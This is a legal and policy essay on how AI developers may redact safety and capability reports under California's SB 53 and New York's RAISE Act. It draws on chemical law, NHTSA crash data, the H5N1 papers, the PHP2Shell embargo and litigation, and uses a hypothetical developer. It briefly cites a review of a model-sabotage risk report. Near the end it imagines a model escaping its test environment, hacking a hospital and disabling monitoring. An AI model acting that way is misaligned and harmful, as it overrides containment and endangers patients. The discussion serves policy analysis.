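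On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training-transparency law. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's account of its own too abstract. The company had conceded that many developers use overlapping datasets, and had not alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. In his order, Bernal criticized "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Companies must describe a secret in order to protect it, but courts routinely let them file such details under seal, so xAI could have been more specific without telling its rivals.

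The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends. xAI argues that even a partial list of sources would show rivals what to collect, and California replies that the company still hasn't named a specific secret. The court had not ruled by November 28. The case before Judge Bernal is on hold, but developers still have to publish their summaries.

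The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports California in the case, links training data to reports about dangerous capabilities. Its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that leaving certain material out of the training data is probably the best safeguard against a model helping with weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so.

Hattingh expects SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to be safer from such lawsuits, because they concern mass casualties and let developers redact trade secrets. That seems right for the property claim, but the speech claim doesn't depend on secrecy, and it was the one on which Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. He applied a fairly lenient test because he thought the summaries help customers compare products. It is harder to say that about safety frameworks, so a broad ruling for xAI could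 endanger the rules on what developers must publish. Confidential filings would be at less risk, because Judge Bernal distinguished a duty to address the public from a duty to report to the government.

### Laws that deny secrecy to safety data

Chemical companies have worked for decades under rules that treat safety results differently from product recipes. The pesticide law that Monsanto challenged makes available to the public the aims, methods and results of tests on a registered product, along with information about its effects on people and the environment. It generally keeps secret the manufacturing process and the identity of added ingredients that do not themselves kill pests, but the EPA can disclose these too if it finds that disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk.

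The Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers most industrial chemicals, has a similar rule for health and safety studies. A company cannot keep a study of a marketed chemical confidential, except for parts that would reveal how it makes the substance or the proportions of a mixture. Since a 2016 amendment, companies have had to justify most other secrecy claims when they make them. Those claims lapse after ten years unless the company renews and justifies them again, but claims about manufacturing processes and a few other details have no such deadline. The EPA must review nearly all claims to hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need justification.

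Under rules like these, Halden would have to publish its test score and failure rate but could keep its training method secret. It would probably have to publish the test set-up too, since the pesticide law treats test methods as safety information. To withhold the set-up, Halden would need a reason other than trade secrecy, such as its usefulness to an attacker.

But the pesticide law also restricts how rivals can use published data, a protection AI developers lack. A rival may read the data on a new active ingredient, but for ten years it needs permission to rely on them to register its own product, and for some years after that it must offer to pay. Companies can therefore publish their tests without letting competitors use them for free. Developers don't have to register AI models, so a rival that read Halden's set-up could use it immediately. That is a good reason to copy the chemical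 laws' treatment of results before their treatment of methods.

Hattingh proposes a more flexible rule. Developers could not redact a trade secret if readers need that information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk or how the company manages that risk. This would stop developers from redacting the set-up when it mattered, but they would make the first judgment about what readers need. He also proposes a procedure for challenging redactions, in which the attorney general would review each claim and the company could suggest another way to give the same information. He considers the rule more important than the procedure, because developers would also know early on that trade secrecy has limits.

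### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require of a redaction

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, requires any redaction to be "necessary" to protect trade secrets or one of the listed security interests, or to comply with another law. The developer must state the redaction's "character and justification", as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the rule almost word for word.

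Halden might explain a redaction with the note "Two paragraphs on the tools and instructions used in the intrusion tests, removed because a competitor could copy them", or with just "Trade secret". The second note gives a reader almost no information, but neither law has a standard that clearly rules it out.

The rule also covers only redactions. SB 53 requires *summaries* of risk assessments and their results, and the developer chooses what goes into them. Halden could write that its filter "blocks the great majority of attempts" and never mention the 6%. Because it redacted nothing, it would have no redaction to describe or justify and no unredacted text to retain. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits what a summary can say, but a vague sentence can still be true.

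A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. California's attorney general has no express right to see the unredacted originals. Hattingh noted in September 2025 that the other states' draft bills, including New York's, would have let officials request the unredacted text. New York's final redaction rule only requires the developer to keep it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the state's new AI office can write regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements. The office might use that power to restore officials' access.

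In both states, an attorney general who suspects an improper redaction would have to investigate or go to court. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that enforcement of SB 53 will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to verify companies' claims. The five-year rule at least preserves the evidence, although SB 53 does not specify when the five years start.

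### Secrets that belong to someone else

Halden may also hold secrets that belong to other companies. Suppose it licensed the fifty intrusion exercises from a testing firm under a non-disclosure agreement. SB 53 lets a developer protect "the frontier developer's trade secrets", which don't include the testing firm's. Andrea Martinez argues in the *American University Business Law Review* that a developer in this position risks breaching its contract if it redacts too little and breaking SB 53 if it redacts too much.

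She suggests that a developer could rely on the clause about complying with other laws. That works if the exercises are a trade secret, because trade secret law forbids Halden to disclose what it agreed to keep confidential. It works less well for information that is confidential only under the contract, such as the testing firm's fees, because a contract is not a federal or state law.

Martinez also points out that the redaction rule applies only to published documents, so it doesn't cover the summaries that developers send to Cal OES. Non-disclosure agreements usually allow disclosures that the law compels, but that exception may not cover optional SB 53 disclosures, such as an amended incident report. She advises companies to write SB 53 into their contracts and to consider giving partners notice before disclosing anything.

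The danger is probably smaller than she fears. Cal OES requires a summary of the internal-use assessment, and Halden could explain how H-7 performed without reproducing any of the exercises. The optional disclosures are a bigger problem, because a cautious lawyer would advise Halden to send nothing. An agreement meant to protect a testing firm's property could then prevent the state from getting a useful update about an incident.

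### How Tesla used a broad claim

Federal crash data on automated driving show what companies can withhold when secrecy is easy to claim. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems, and it publishes the reports in spreadsheets. Companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

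In the data that NHTSA had published by late 2025, Tesla had routinely claimed all three as confidential. The spreadsheet gave the date, the city and the severity of any injury, but a notice about confidential business information replaced the account of the crash, so readers could not learn what the car had done. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, left its accounts readable.

If such accounts gave competitors a real advantage, Waymo would have had the same reason to hide them. Tesla's defenders could answer that Tesla has millions of customers' cars on the road, so its reports might reveal patterns that a smaller fleet's would not, whereas Waymo gains from showing cities that it is safe. In June 2025, in a case The Washington Post had brought to obtain crash data, Tesla told a federal court in Washington that rivals could use the details to judge how well each version of its hardware and software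 worked. Buyers could use them for the same purpose, and the *Monsanto* footnote does not treat sales lost that way as the loss of a trade secret.

Waymo has also claimed confidentiality. In 2022 it sued California's motor vehicle department to keep parts of a permit application from someone who had requested it, and a Sacramento judge sided with the company. The problem is less any one carmaker than a form that lets companies claim a whole field as confidential. Still, NHTSA has the full text of every Tesla crash account and can investigate a pattern of crashes that the public can't see. When an AI developer blacks out part of its published framework, the state usually doesn't have a fuller copy.

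### Who reads the missing passages

Some developers have voluntarily let outsiders read the unredacted originals. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work people gave it. In a review of the version dated February 11, METR (2026) described the redactions planned for the public version and assessed the overall argument. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It also found several supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

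METR later reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report, on the danger that models could automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its reviewers saw a version with five passages that the public one lacks, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to point out where their conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see.

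A review like this helps readers judge a report they can't read in full. They don't know what the five passages contain, but they know that a skeptical outsider read them and still reached a stated conclusion. The weakness is that Anthropic chose the reviewer and could have chosen not to have one.

In October 2026 Anthropic made the arrangement more permanent. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group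 to delay publication.

The two companies' powers to redact may turn out very different in practice. "Confidential information" is a much wider category than trade secrets, and normally includes whatever a company has not chosen to make public. If an assessor measured a 6% failure rate at OpenAI, the company could be entitled to remove that figure from the assessor's report. Much depends on whether assessors may tell readers that they disagree with a redaction. If they may, an unreasonable redaction would embarrass the company, which gives it a reason to redact sparingly.

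Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, can demand documents by law, and write confidential reports that the bank cannot edit. Embedded evaluators have weaker powers but more freedom to speak, so the public may learn more from them as long as the company continues to let them in.

### Proving later what a passage said

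An outside reviewer can vouch only for the text it read. METR received two versions of the sabotage report, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected the public version to match the later one in content, "though not necessarily in exact wording". A published cryptographic hash of the reviewed version would let anyone check whether the public version is identical. A hash recorded in 2026 would also let an attorney general confirm in 2029 that the original in a company's archive is the text the company redacted.

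A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a widely used one, the string has 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to an unknown text, or to find two texts that produce the same string. A developer could use it like this:

1. Halden cuts the paragraph about its filter from the published report and saves the exact text in a file.
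2. It generates a long random number, known as a salt, and adds it to the file.
3. It computes the hash of the file and prints the 64 characters beside the black bar.
4. Years later, it gives the file, with the salt, to an investigator, a court or the public.
5. Anyone who has the file computes the hash again. If the result matches the printed one, the text is the one that Halden withheld.

The salt matters because some secrets are easy to guess. If the hash covered only the sentence "The failure rate is 6.0%", a reader could hash that sentence with each of the 1,001 values from 0.0 to 100.0, and a laptop would find the match almost instantly. A random 256-bit salt makes such guessing infeasible until Halden reveals the salt.

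Halden should also hash each passage separately. It could then reveal the failure rate to a court without revealing the filter's design. A reviewer such as METR could publish the hashes of the passages it had read, so readers would know that the reviewer and the developer were referring to the same text.

The technique takes almost no effort and gives rivals no usable information, so trade secrecy is a poor excuse for refusing to use it. A matching hash shows that the text has not changed, but not that the text is true or that Halden had a good reason to hide it. The printed string is also useless if Halden refuses to produce the file or loses the salt. SB 53's duty to retain the unredacted information would presumably not cover the salt unless the Legislature or a regulator said so.

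## What could a capability report teach an attacker?

SB 53 lets Halden redact the set-up that raised H-7's score on the grounds that it is dangerous, as well as on the grounds that a rival might copy it. But almost any fact about a powerful model would give some help to a person who wants to misuse it, so a developer that redacts because of danger has to decide how much help justifies a redaction.

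### Four levels of detail

Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which true information can do harm, and three of them matter most for capability reports. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. After one country showed that a nuclear bomb was possible, for example, others could expect their own efforts to succeed. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Attackers have many options and don't know which will work best, so expert advice on where to look helps them.

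A capability report can create all three hazards. The table arranges Halden's findings as a ladder, from a bare warning to a working attack.

| Level of detail | What Halden would publish | Main hazard | What attackers gain | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | "H-7 has crossed our threshold for cyberattacks." | Idea | Knowledge that a model can now do this | A reason to install updates faster and to question Halden |
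| How strong it is | The warning, plus "H-7 solved 41 of 50 intrusion exercises. Experts averaged 29." | Attention | A reason to try H-7 before other models | A way to compare H-7 with earlier models and judge the urgency |
| How testers drew it out | The score, plus the annex with the tools, instructions and settings | Data | A way to get expert-level hacking out of H-7, and perhaps out of other models | Outside testers can repeat the test and look for mistakes |
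| The dangerous output | All of that, plus the log of H-7 breaking into Corvane's software | Data | An attack that works without H-7 | Corvane can write its fix |

Attackers who know only how strong H-7 is still have to get access to it, get past its filter and work out how to use it well. Having the set-up lets them skip the last step, and having the log means they don't need H-7 at all.

Fewer defenders benefit from each added level of detail. Thousands of hospitals can act on a bare warning. Perhaps a few hundred researchers could use the set-up, and only Corvane needs the log, which Halden can send to it privately.

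Halden could also stop between two levels, reporting that special preparation raised H-7's score from 18 exercises to 41 but not describing the preparation. Experts would learn that an ordinary test misses more than half of what H-7 can do, which is probably the most important fact in the report for anyone who tests models. Attackers would learn that a better set-up exists, but they would have to find it themselves.

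Even a short warning can be dangerous if it names a narrow target. Suppose one of 200 widely used products has a serious flaw, and an attacker's own AI model needs a week to search each product. Finding the flaw would take about 100 weeks on average. If Halden reports that H-7 found a way into a file-transfer program popular with hospitals, and only five programs fit that description, the average falls to three weeks. If Halden names Corvane, it falls to one. Either warning would save the attacker almost two years, even if it included no technical detail.

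### The argument for withholding

The case for cutting a passage depends on four claims:

1. Attackers don't already have the information.
2. They could use it if they did.
3. They would not soon get it some other way.
4. Defenders lose less from the cut than attackers would gain from publication.

Bostrom catalogues harms and deliberately does not weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his paper cannot settle whether these claims hold, and each needs to be tested separately.

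**Attackers don't already have it.** This is clearly true of the Corvane flaw. It is only partly true of H-7's set-up, since anyone who follows AI knows that running many copies of a model in parallel can help. But a passage can be an attention hazard even if all its contents are public. Online forums contain thousands of suggested ways to get more out of a model, most of them useless, and attackers would learn from Halden's endorsement which one works.

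Attackers skilled enough to use an incomplete hint can often work out the rest without it, while those who need the hint often lack the skill to use it. Withholding hints therefore matters most for attackers of middling skill. AI models probably enlarge that group, because someone who doesn't understand a hint can give it to a model that does.

The people who write and edit a document may also lack the information to judge what an attacker could do with it. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a paper on an unusually lethal strain of mousepox, a virus that does not endanger people. The paper raised concerns about smallpox, but neither the scientists nor the journal's editors could see the government's classified information on who might possess smallpox.

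**They would not soon get it elsewhere.** Open-weight models trail the strongest closed models by months. If Halden hides that H-7 crossed its threshold in April, a downloadable model might reach the same threshold by the end of the year, and its makers might announce it. Secrecy about a capability's existence therefore lasts a few months at most. That may still be useful if Corvane needs only a few weeks to write a fix.

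Open-weight models strengthen the case for withholding the set-up. Halden can monitor H-7's users, block their requests and close their accounts, but nobody can do that to someone who runs a downloaded model at home. If the set-up also works on other models, it will become more dangerous once an open-weight model catches up with H-7, because attackers could then use it without any safeguards. Halden should therefore consider what the set-up could do with the models people will be able to download next winter. Some set-ups depend on the quirks of a single model and would work poorly on others. Halden could check whether its own transfers by trying it on a few open-weight models.

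**Publishing the details helps attackers more than defenders.** In 2005 the US Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply. Its editors published the study, arguing that the public should know about the danger and that open inquiry makes people safer in the end. Their argument depends on somebody being able to act on the warning, as the dairy industry could. A hospital could do much less with a published description of how to get the most out of H-7.

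The loss to defenders also depends on whether they can get the details privately. If they can, a public redaction costs them little.

Redaction can attract attackers. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Attackers would learn almost as much from a black bar in a paragraph about hospital file-transfer software as from the sentence it covered. Halden would do better to leave the whole topic out of the public version and describe the cut as "a flaw in another company's product, withheld until there is a fix".

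### The bird flu papers

Biologists argued about this publicly in 2011, over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had sent one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had sent the other to *Nature*. Both scientists had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

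US officials consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel the government had set up after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In December all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals cut key parts of both papers, and the government announced the recommendation on December 20. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports the recommendation that the journals publish the "general conclusions highlighting the novel outcome" but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

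In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted an idea hazard to prevent a data hazard. Everyone would learn that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, but the details needed to reproduce the work would stay secret. Whether the virus could adapt this way had been uncertain, and the answer mattered to anyone preparing for a pandemic.

The board had no legal power over the journals, but the journals and the scientists agreed to the cuts. *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them, but nobody managed to produce one. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international system for sending the details to those who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

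Meanwhile 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, and later extended the pause. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, after which 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the government asked the board to review them again.

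The board met on March 29 and 30, 2012, and reversed itself. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The health secretary and Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health, accepted the advice in April (Collins, 2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

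The majority now doubted that an attacker could use the papers. They believed the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They added that the details might help officials recognize dangerous strains in birds and other animals, and that other countries might resent the United States for withholding them.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data could directly help someone make a dangerous virus soon, and that existing surveillance was too weak to use the details quickly. Both sides had read the same manuscripts, questioned the same authors and attended the same meeting, which included a classified security briefing. If specialists can split two to one after all that, a developer's staff could easily misjudge a redaction in the busy weeks before a product launch.

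The board's reasons for changing its mind are also disputed. Its official explanation was that the revised papers and new evidence had altered the balance of risks and benefits. Berns thought the decisive problem was the lack of any way to share the details. Both may be right, because withholding details harms defenders much more when none of them can see what is missing, so only a greater danger can justify it. Supporters and opponents of publication agreed on the "critical need" for a system of controlled access.

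Developers of AI models are somewhat better placed, because their capability reports go to a government office from the start, so at least one outside body has the details. But that office may lack the power to share them. Cal OES, for example, may not have the power to pass them to the hospitals that run Corvane's software.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Security researchers have long had a system for sharing dangerous details. They tell whoever maintains the software, agree on a date, and keep quiet until a fix is ready. In October 2026 they used it for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs some 70% of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let attackers run their own code on a website's server.

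Researchers at the security firm Calif found the PHP flaws in August with the help of restricted OpenAI models, which open-source projects could use through a program called Patch the Planet (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). Researchers had already noticed several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could see how to exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). Calif's team used AI to turn them into working attacks.

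Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, admitted finding one of the flaws in 2024 and then stalling for months. The belief that no attacker could use the information was out of date within two years, and in the meantime almost nobody outside the project could press for a fix.

The companies involved planned to give fixes to the largest web hosts first and release them to everyone on October 21, but the news leaked early. One source, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, was a forum user who hadn't known about the restrictions. Chainguard, a software security company, also released fixes before the agreed date. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*,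 argues that those reports don't hold up and that Chainguard was wrong to release early.

The early notice helped attackers because it told them where to look. Someone who hears that PHP has a critical flaw, and that a fix is coming within days, can immediately have an AI model search for it. An early fix reveals more, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what has changed.

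Website owners learned about the danger before most of them could get the fix, so shutting down was their safest option. Government agencies and media organizations around the world took their sites offline on October 21, according to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), which notes that the shutdowns are not evidence that anyone had hacked those sites. Six weeks later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the emergency had been real or the security industry had overreacted.

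Attacks did follow, but on a smaller scale than many people had feared:

- **October 17.** Amazon's sensors recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, four days before the patches (InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).
- **October 21.** Example attack code was circulating and several security companies had seen attempts by the time the patches came out, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*. Mass activity began shortly afterwards.
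- **October 23.** Attackers had had "limited success", although the head of the internet company Cloudflare reported a huge rise in attempts (Fadilpašić, 2026, in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*).
- **October 28.** Hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, hit targets in four countries and got into a network linked to the US government, according to Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*.
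- **October 30.** Whittaker concluded that the embargo had largely held and that there had been no initial wave of mass hacks, but that many servers still lacked the fix.

Whittaker credits the secrecy for much of this, but he also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. The shutdowns may have helped too. A single episode can't show how much each factor contributed.

The October 17 attempt is the best evidence against longer secrecy. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. In either case, each extra day of secrecy would have helped them, because most of their targets didn't know they needed to protect themselves.

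Halden could handle the Corvane flaw in the same way. It would tell Corvane everything, agree on a date, and publish once the fix was out. If it saw signs that someone was already using the flaw, it would warn the hospitals sooner. This plan works because the flaw needs to stay secret only until it is fixed. H-7's set-up shows how to get more out of a model, and no patch can remove that knowledge. Halden would have to review that redaction from time to time and lift it once the method was common knowledge or no longer worked on H-7's successors.

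### What safety reports leave out

AI developers' published reports on new models already leave out much of the most sensitive detail. Developers usually keep most of their test questions private, because a question about a weapon can itself be dangerous and a future model might learn the answers from the published test. They also share the most sensitive details with a few outsiders. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share many details of their tests with national AI safety institutes.

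Readers can't easily tell whether a report left out a detail from caution or carelessness. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found that reports often omit basic facts about how a test worked. Some developers had changed a published test without clearly explaining how, so their scores could not safely be compared with anyone else's. Disclosing this information would not help an attacker.

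As a remedy, McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It covers benchmark tests, in which a model answers questions or completes tasks from a fixed set. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and dropped or changed criteria that reviewers flagged as too sensitive. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each.

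Many of the criteria concern information that is nearly useless to an attacker, such as the number of questions, how testers graded the answers, which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were on and how human experts did. STREAM treats the riskier items differently:

| What readers need to know | What STREAM recommends | What it could look like for H-7 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard the test was | One sample question and answer, with dangerous parts blacked out, and a note on whether it is typical | One intrusion exercise, with the software's name and the steps removed |
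| What the score means | The score, and the ranges that would count for or against a dangerous ability, with a note on whether the developer set them beforehand | "41 of 50. We decided in advance that fewer than 20 would rule out expert-level ability." |
| How testers drew the ability out | A description in enough detail to judge the effort | "We gave H-7 additional tools and ran twenty copies in parallel." |
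| Anything too dangerous to print | Leave it out, show it to an independent body, and include that body's statement | A statement from CAISI that it has read the annex |

To show how much a redacted sample can still convey, McCaslin and colleagues invented a question about modifying a pathogen and blacked out the pathogen's name, the trait and the procedure. A reader can still see what kind of task it is, roughly how many words each cut removed, and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. Halden could describe its own cuts under SB 53 in the same way.

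Ranges help interpret a score. In the STREAM example, a developer announces beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of a science student, is strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the ability, and calls for more tests. Because of this announcement, the developer can't change the threshold after seeing the result.

Some developers may prefer to publish a range instead of a score. Halden could write only that H-7 did "better than the average expert." Attackers would lose almost nothing, since they care whether H-7 can do the job, not whether it solved 41 exercises or 44. But researchers could no longer measure how fast models are improving. A range also would not satisfy STREAM, which asks for statistics such as the average or best result and a measure of uncertainty.

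Ranges make more sense for detailed breakdowns. If Halden listed H-7's score for each type of intrusion, it would show attackers where the model could help them most. This is an attention hazard, and a similar breakdown for biological weapons could be a serious one. A developer could publish the overall score, give broad ranges for the categories, and let an outside body see the exact figures.

STREAM does not penalize a developer for leaving out a dangerous detail, as long as the report confirms that an independent body received that detail and the body provides a statement about it. This solves part of the problem that the H5N1 board could not solve, because someone outside the company has to see the missing material, but it doesn't get the material to the people who could act on it. It also relies on the judgment of the independent body, whose staff might disagree as the board's members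 did. The statement would be more informative if it described any such disagreements and how much the conclusions depended on them.

The standard also measures only how well a developer reports its tests. McCaslin and colleagues note that a report can meet every criterion even if the tests were badly flawed, provided it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws. A redaction can remove that information. If Halden's testers had given H-7 poor tools, the evidence would be in the withheld annex, and only CAISI could find the mistake.

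## Can a confidential report still be subpoenaed, leaked or stolen?

An exemption from a public records law only blocks public records requests. Judges, grand juries, other agencies and legislatures have their own legal powers to demand a document, and SB 53 does not limit those powers. The exemption also does not prevent leaks or hacking.

### Where SB 53 and the RAISE Act are silent

The reporting section of SB 53, which the legal research site CounselStack reproduces, exempts three kinds of report from the California Public Records Act. It has no rule on subpoenas, the use of reports at trial, or discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence. The Public Records Act, by its own terms, doesn't affect litigants' discovery rights. New York's exemption still applies when one state agency passes a report to another, but it too is only an exemption from a records law.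 New York judges can still protect papers that an official received in confidence if they find that secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure would.

California's legislators passed a stronger confidentiality rule in the same session as SB 53. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 979* (2025), which Newsom signed four days after SB 53, tells Cal OES to write a playbook by January 1, 2027 for sharing information about cyber threats that involve AI. Threat information that a company shares under the playbook is confidential "notwithstanding any other law", and officials may pass it only to state employees and contractors whom the state has approved to receive it. Cal OES will run two systems with different rules. Officials could send the Corvane flaw to the Legislature if Halden put it in an incident report, but if Halden sent it through the playbook, they could not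 send it to the Legislature or the hospitals.

The difference in wording would matter in court. California's official information privilege lets a public body refuse to reveal what an official learned in confidence. If a statute forbids disclosure, the judge must accept the refusal. Otherwise the judge weighs the need for secrecy against the need for the evidence, and must not count the agency's own interest in the outcome of the case. The playbook law forbids disclosure, but SB 53 only frees Cal OES from having to disclose incident reports, so the agency would probably have to persuade the judge that the need for secrecy is greater. It has a better argument for withholding internal-use summaries, because SB 53 orders it to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. A judge might treat that order as a ban on disclosure, though nobody has tested this.

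Two other privileges could help. Halden can refuse to reveal a trade secret, unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or cause some other injustice. The state can withhold the identity of anyone who reported a violation of the law to the officials who enforce it, which should cover an employee who wrote to the attorney general.

None of these binds a federal grand jury, because federal courts apply their own privilege rules in criminal cases. Grand jurors and prosecutors must keep what they see secret, but prosecutors can use the report at trial if they bring charges.

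### One lawsuit, step by step

Suppose H-7, running as an agent inside Halden, escapes its test environment, breaks into a hospital through the Corvane flaw and disables a monitoring system. A patient dies. Halden files a critical safety incident report with Cal OES, and the patient's daughter sues the company for negligence in a California court.

Her lawyers would go to Halden first. A party to a lawsuit has to answer demands for documents, normally within 30 days, and Halden has the report, its drafts and the logs it draws on. The lawyers could also subpoena Cal OES, mainly to check that the two copies match. A copy at CAISI would be harder to get. State courts cannot enforce subpoenas against the federal government, so the lawyers would have to ask the Commerce Department under its own rules and sue in federal court if it refused.

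Cal OES would claim the official information privilege, and the judge could read the report in private before ruling. The daughter strongly needs the evidence, but Cal OES could reply that Halden has the same facts. The judge might well protect the state's copy and order Halden to produce its own.

Halden would claim that parts of the material are trade secrets. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people suing over a crash wanted the formula for a tire's rubber. A California appeals court held that once a company shows that something is a trade secret, the other side must show that it needs the secret to prove or defend a material part of the case, and that the plaintiffs had not done so. Under that test, the daughter would probably get the 6% failure rate, for which the trade secret claim is weak anyway, but might never see how Halden trained H-7.

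Halden might also argue that the findings are privileged because its lawyers commissioned the investigation. Capital One tried this argument after a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans in 2019. The next year a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give customers the report that the security firm Mandiant had written, partly because the bank would have wanted such a report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant.

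A company can lose legal privilege over a document by sharing it with a government. In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeals court held that a company had waived privilege over an internal investigation by giving the results to federal authorities, despite a confidentiality agreement. Courts are less likely to find that a compelled disclosure waives privilege, so Halden would risk less by filing only the report SB 53 requires than by also volunteering its lawyers' analysis.

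The judge would probably let the daughter's side have the sensitive documents under a protective order, which limits who may read them and what those readers may do with them. The order works only if everyone it binds obeys it. In 2006 an expert witness in lawsuits over Eli Lilly's drug Zyprexa gave confidential company documents to an Alaska lawyer, who had sent him a subpoena in an unrelated case. The lawyer passed them to *The New York Times* and others. A federal judge found that the men had schemed to get around the order, but the newspaper had already published its story.

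Next, a lawyer may attach the report to a court filing. California's sealing rules don't cover papers filed in a discovery dispute, so at that stage the report can stay confidential fairly easily. If the lawyer attaches it to a motion that could decide the case, the judge may seal it only after finding that publication would probably harm an overriding interest and that no narrower measure would protect that interest. Details of the set-up that drew out H-7's hacking ability might meet that standard, but the failure rate probably would not.

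If the case reached trial, the daughter's lawyer could read the incident report to the jury. Courts usually exclude statements made outside the courtroom as hearsay, but they allow a party's own statements when the other side uses them. One candid sentence to Cal OES, such as "an engineer had switched off the containment check", could decide the case. Most lawsuits settle before trial, and the parties then usually return or destroy the protected documents.

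### Congress and the Trade Secrets Act

FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress, because the Act "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". Agencies take "Congress" to mean either house, or a committee acting officially, so they treat a member who writes without a committee's backing like any other requester. The chair of a committee that oversees the Commerce Department could ask CAISI for all eight of Halden's items. The administration could delay or claim executive privilege, and the committee could then subpoena Halden.

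FOIA does not stop the committee from publishing what it receives, and the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution or lawsuits for their legislative acts. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and put the rest into the record. The Supreme Court held a year later that a grand jury could not question him or his aide about the hearing. Courts generally presume that committees will handle business secrets responsibly, but a company has little recourse if a committee does not.

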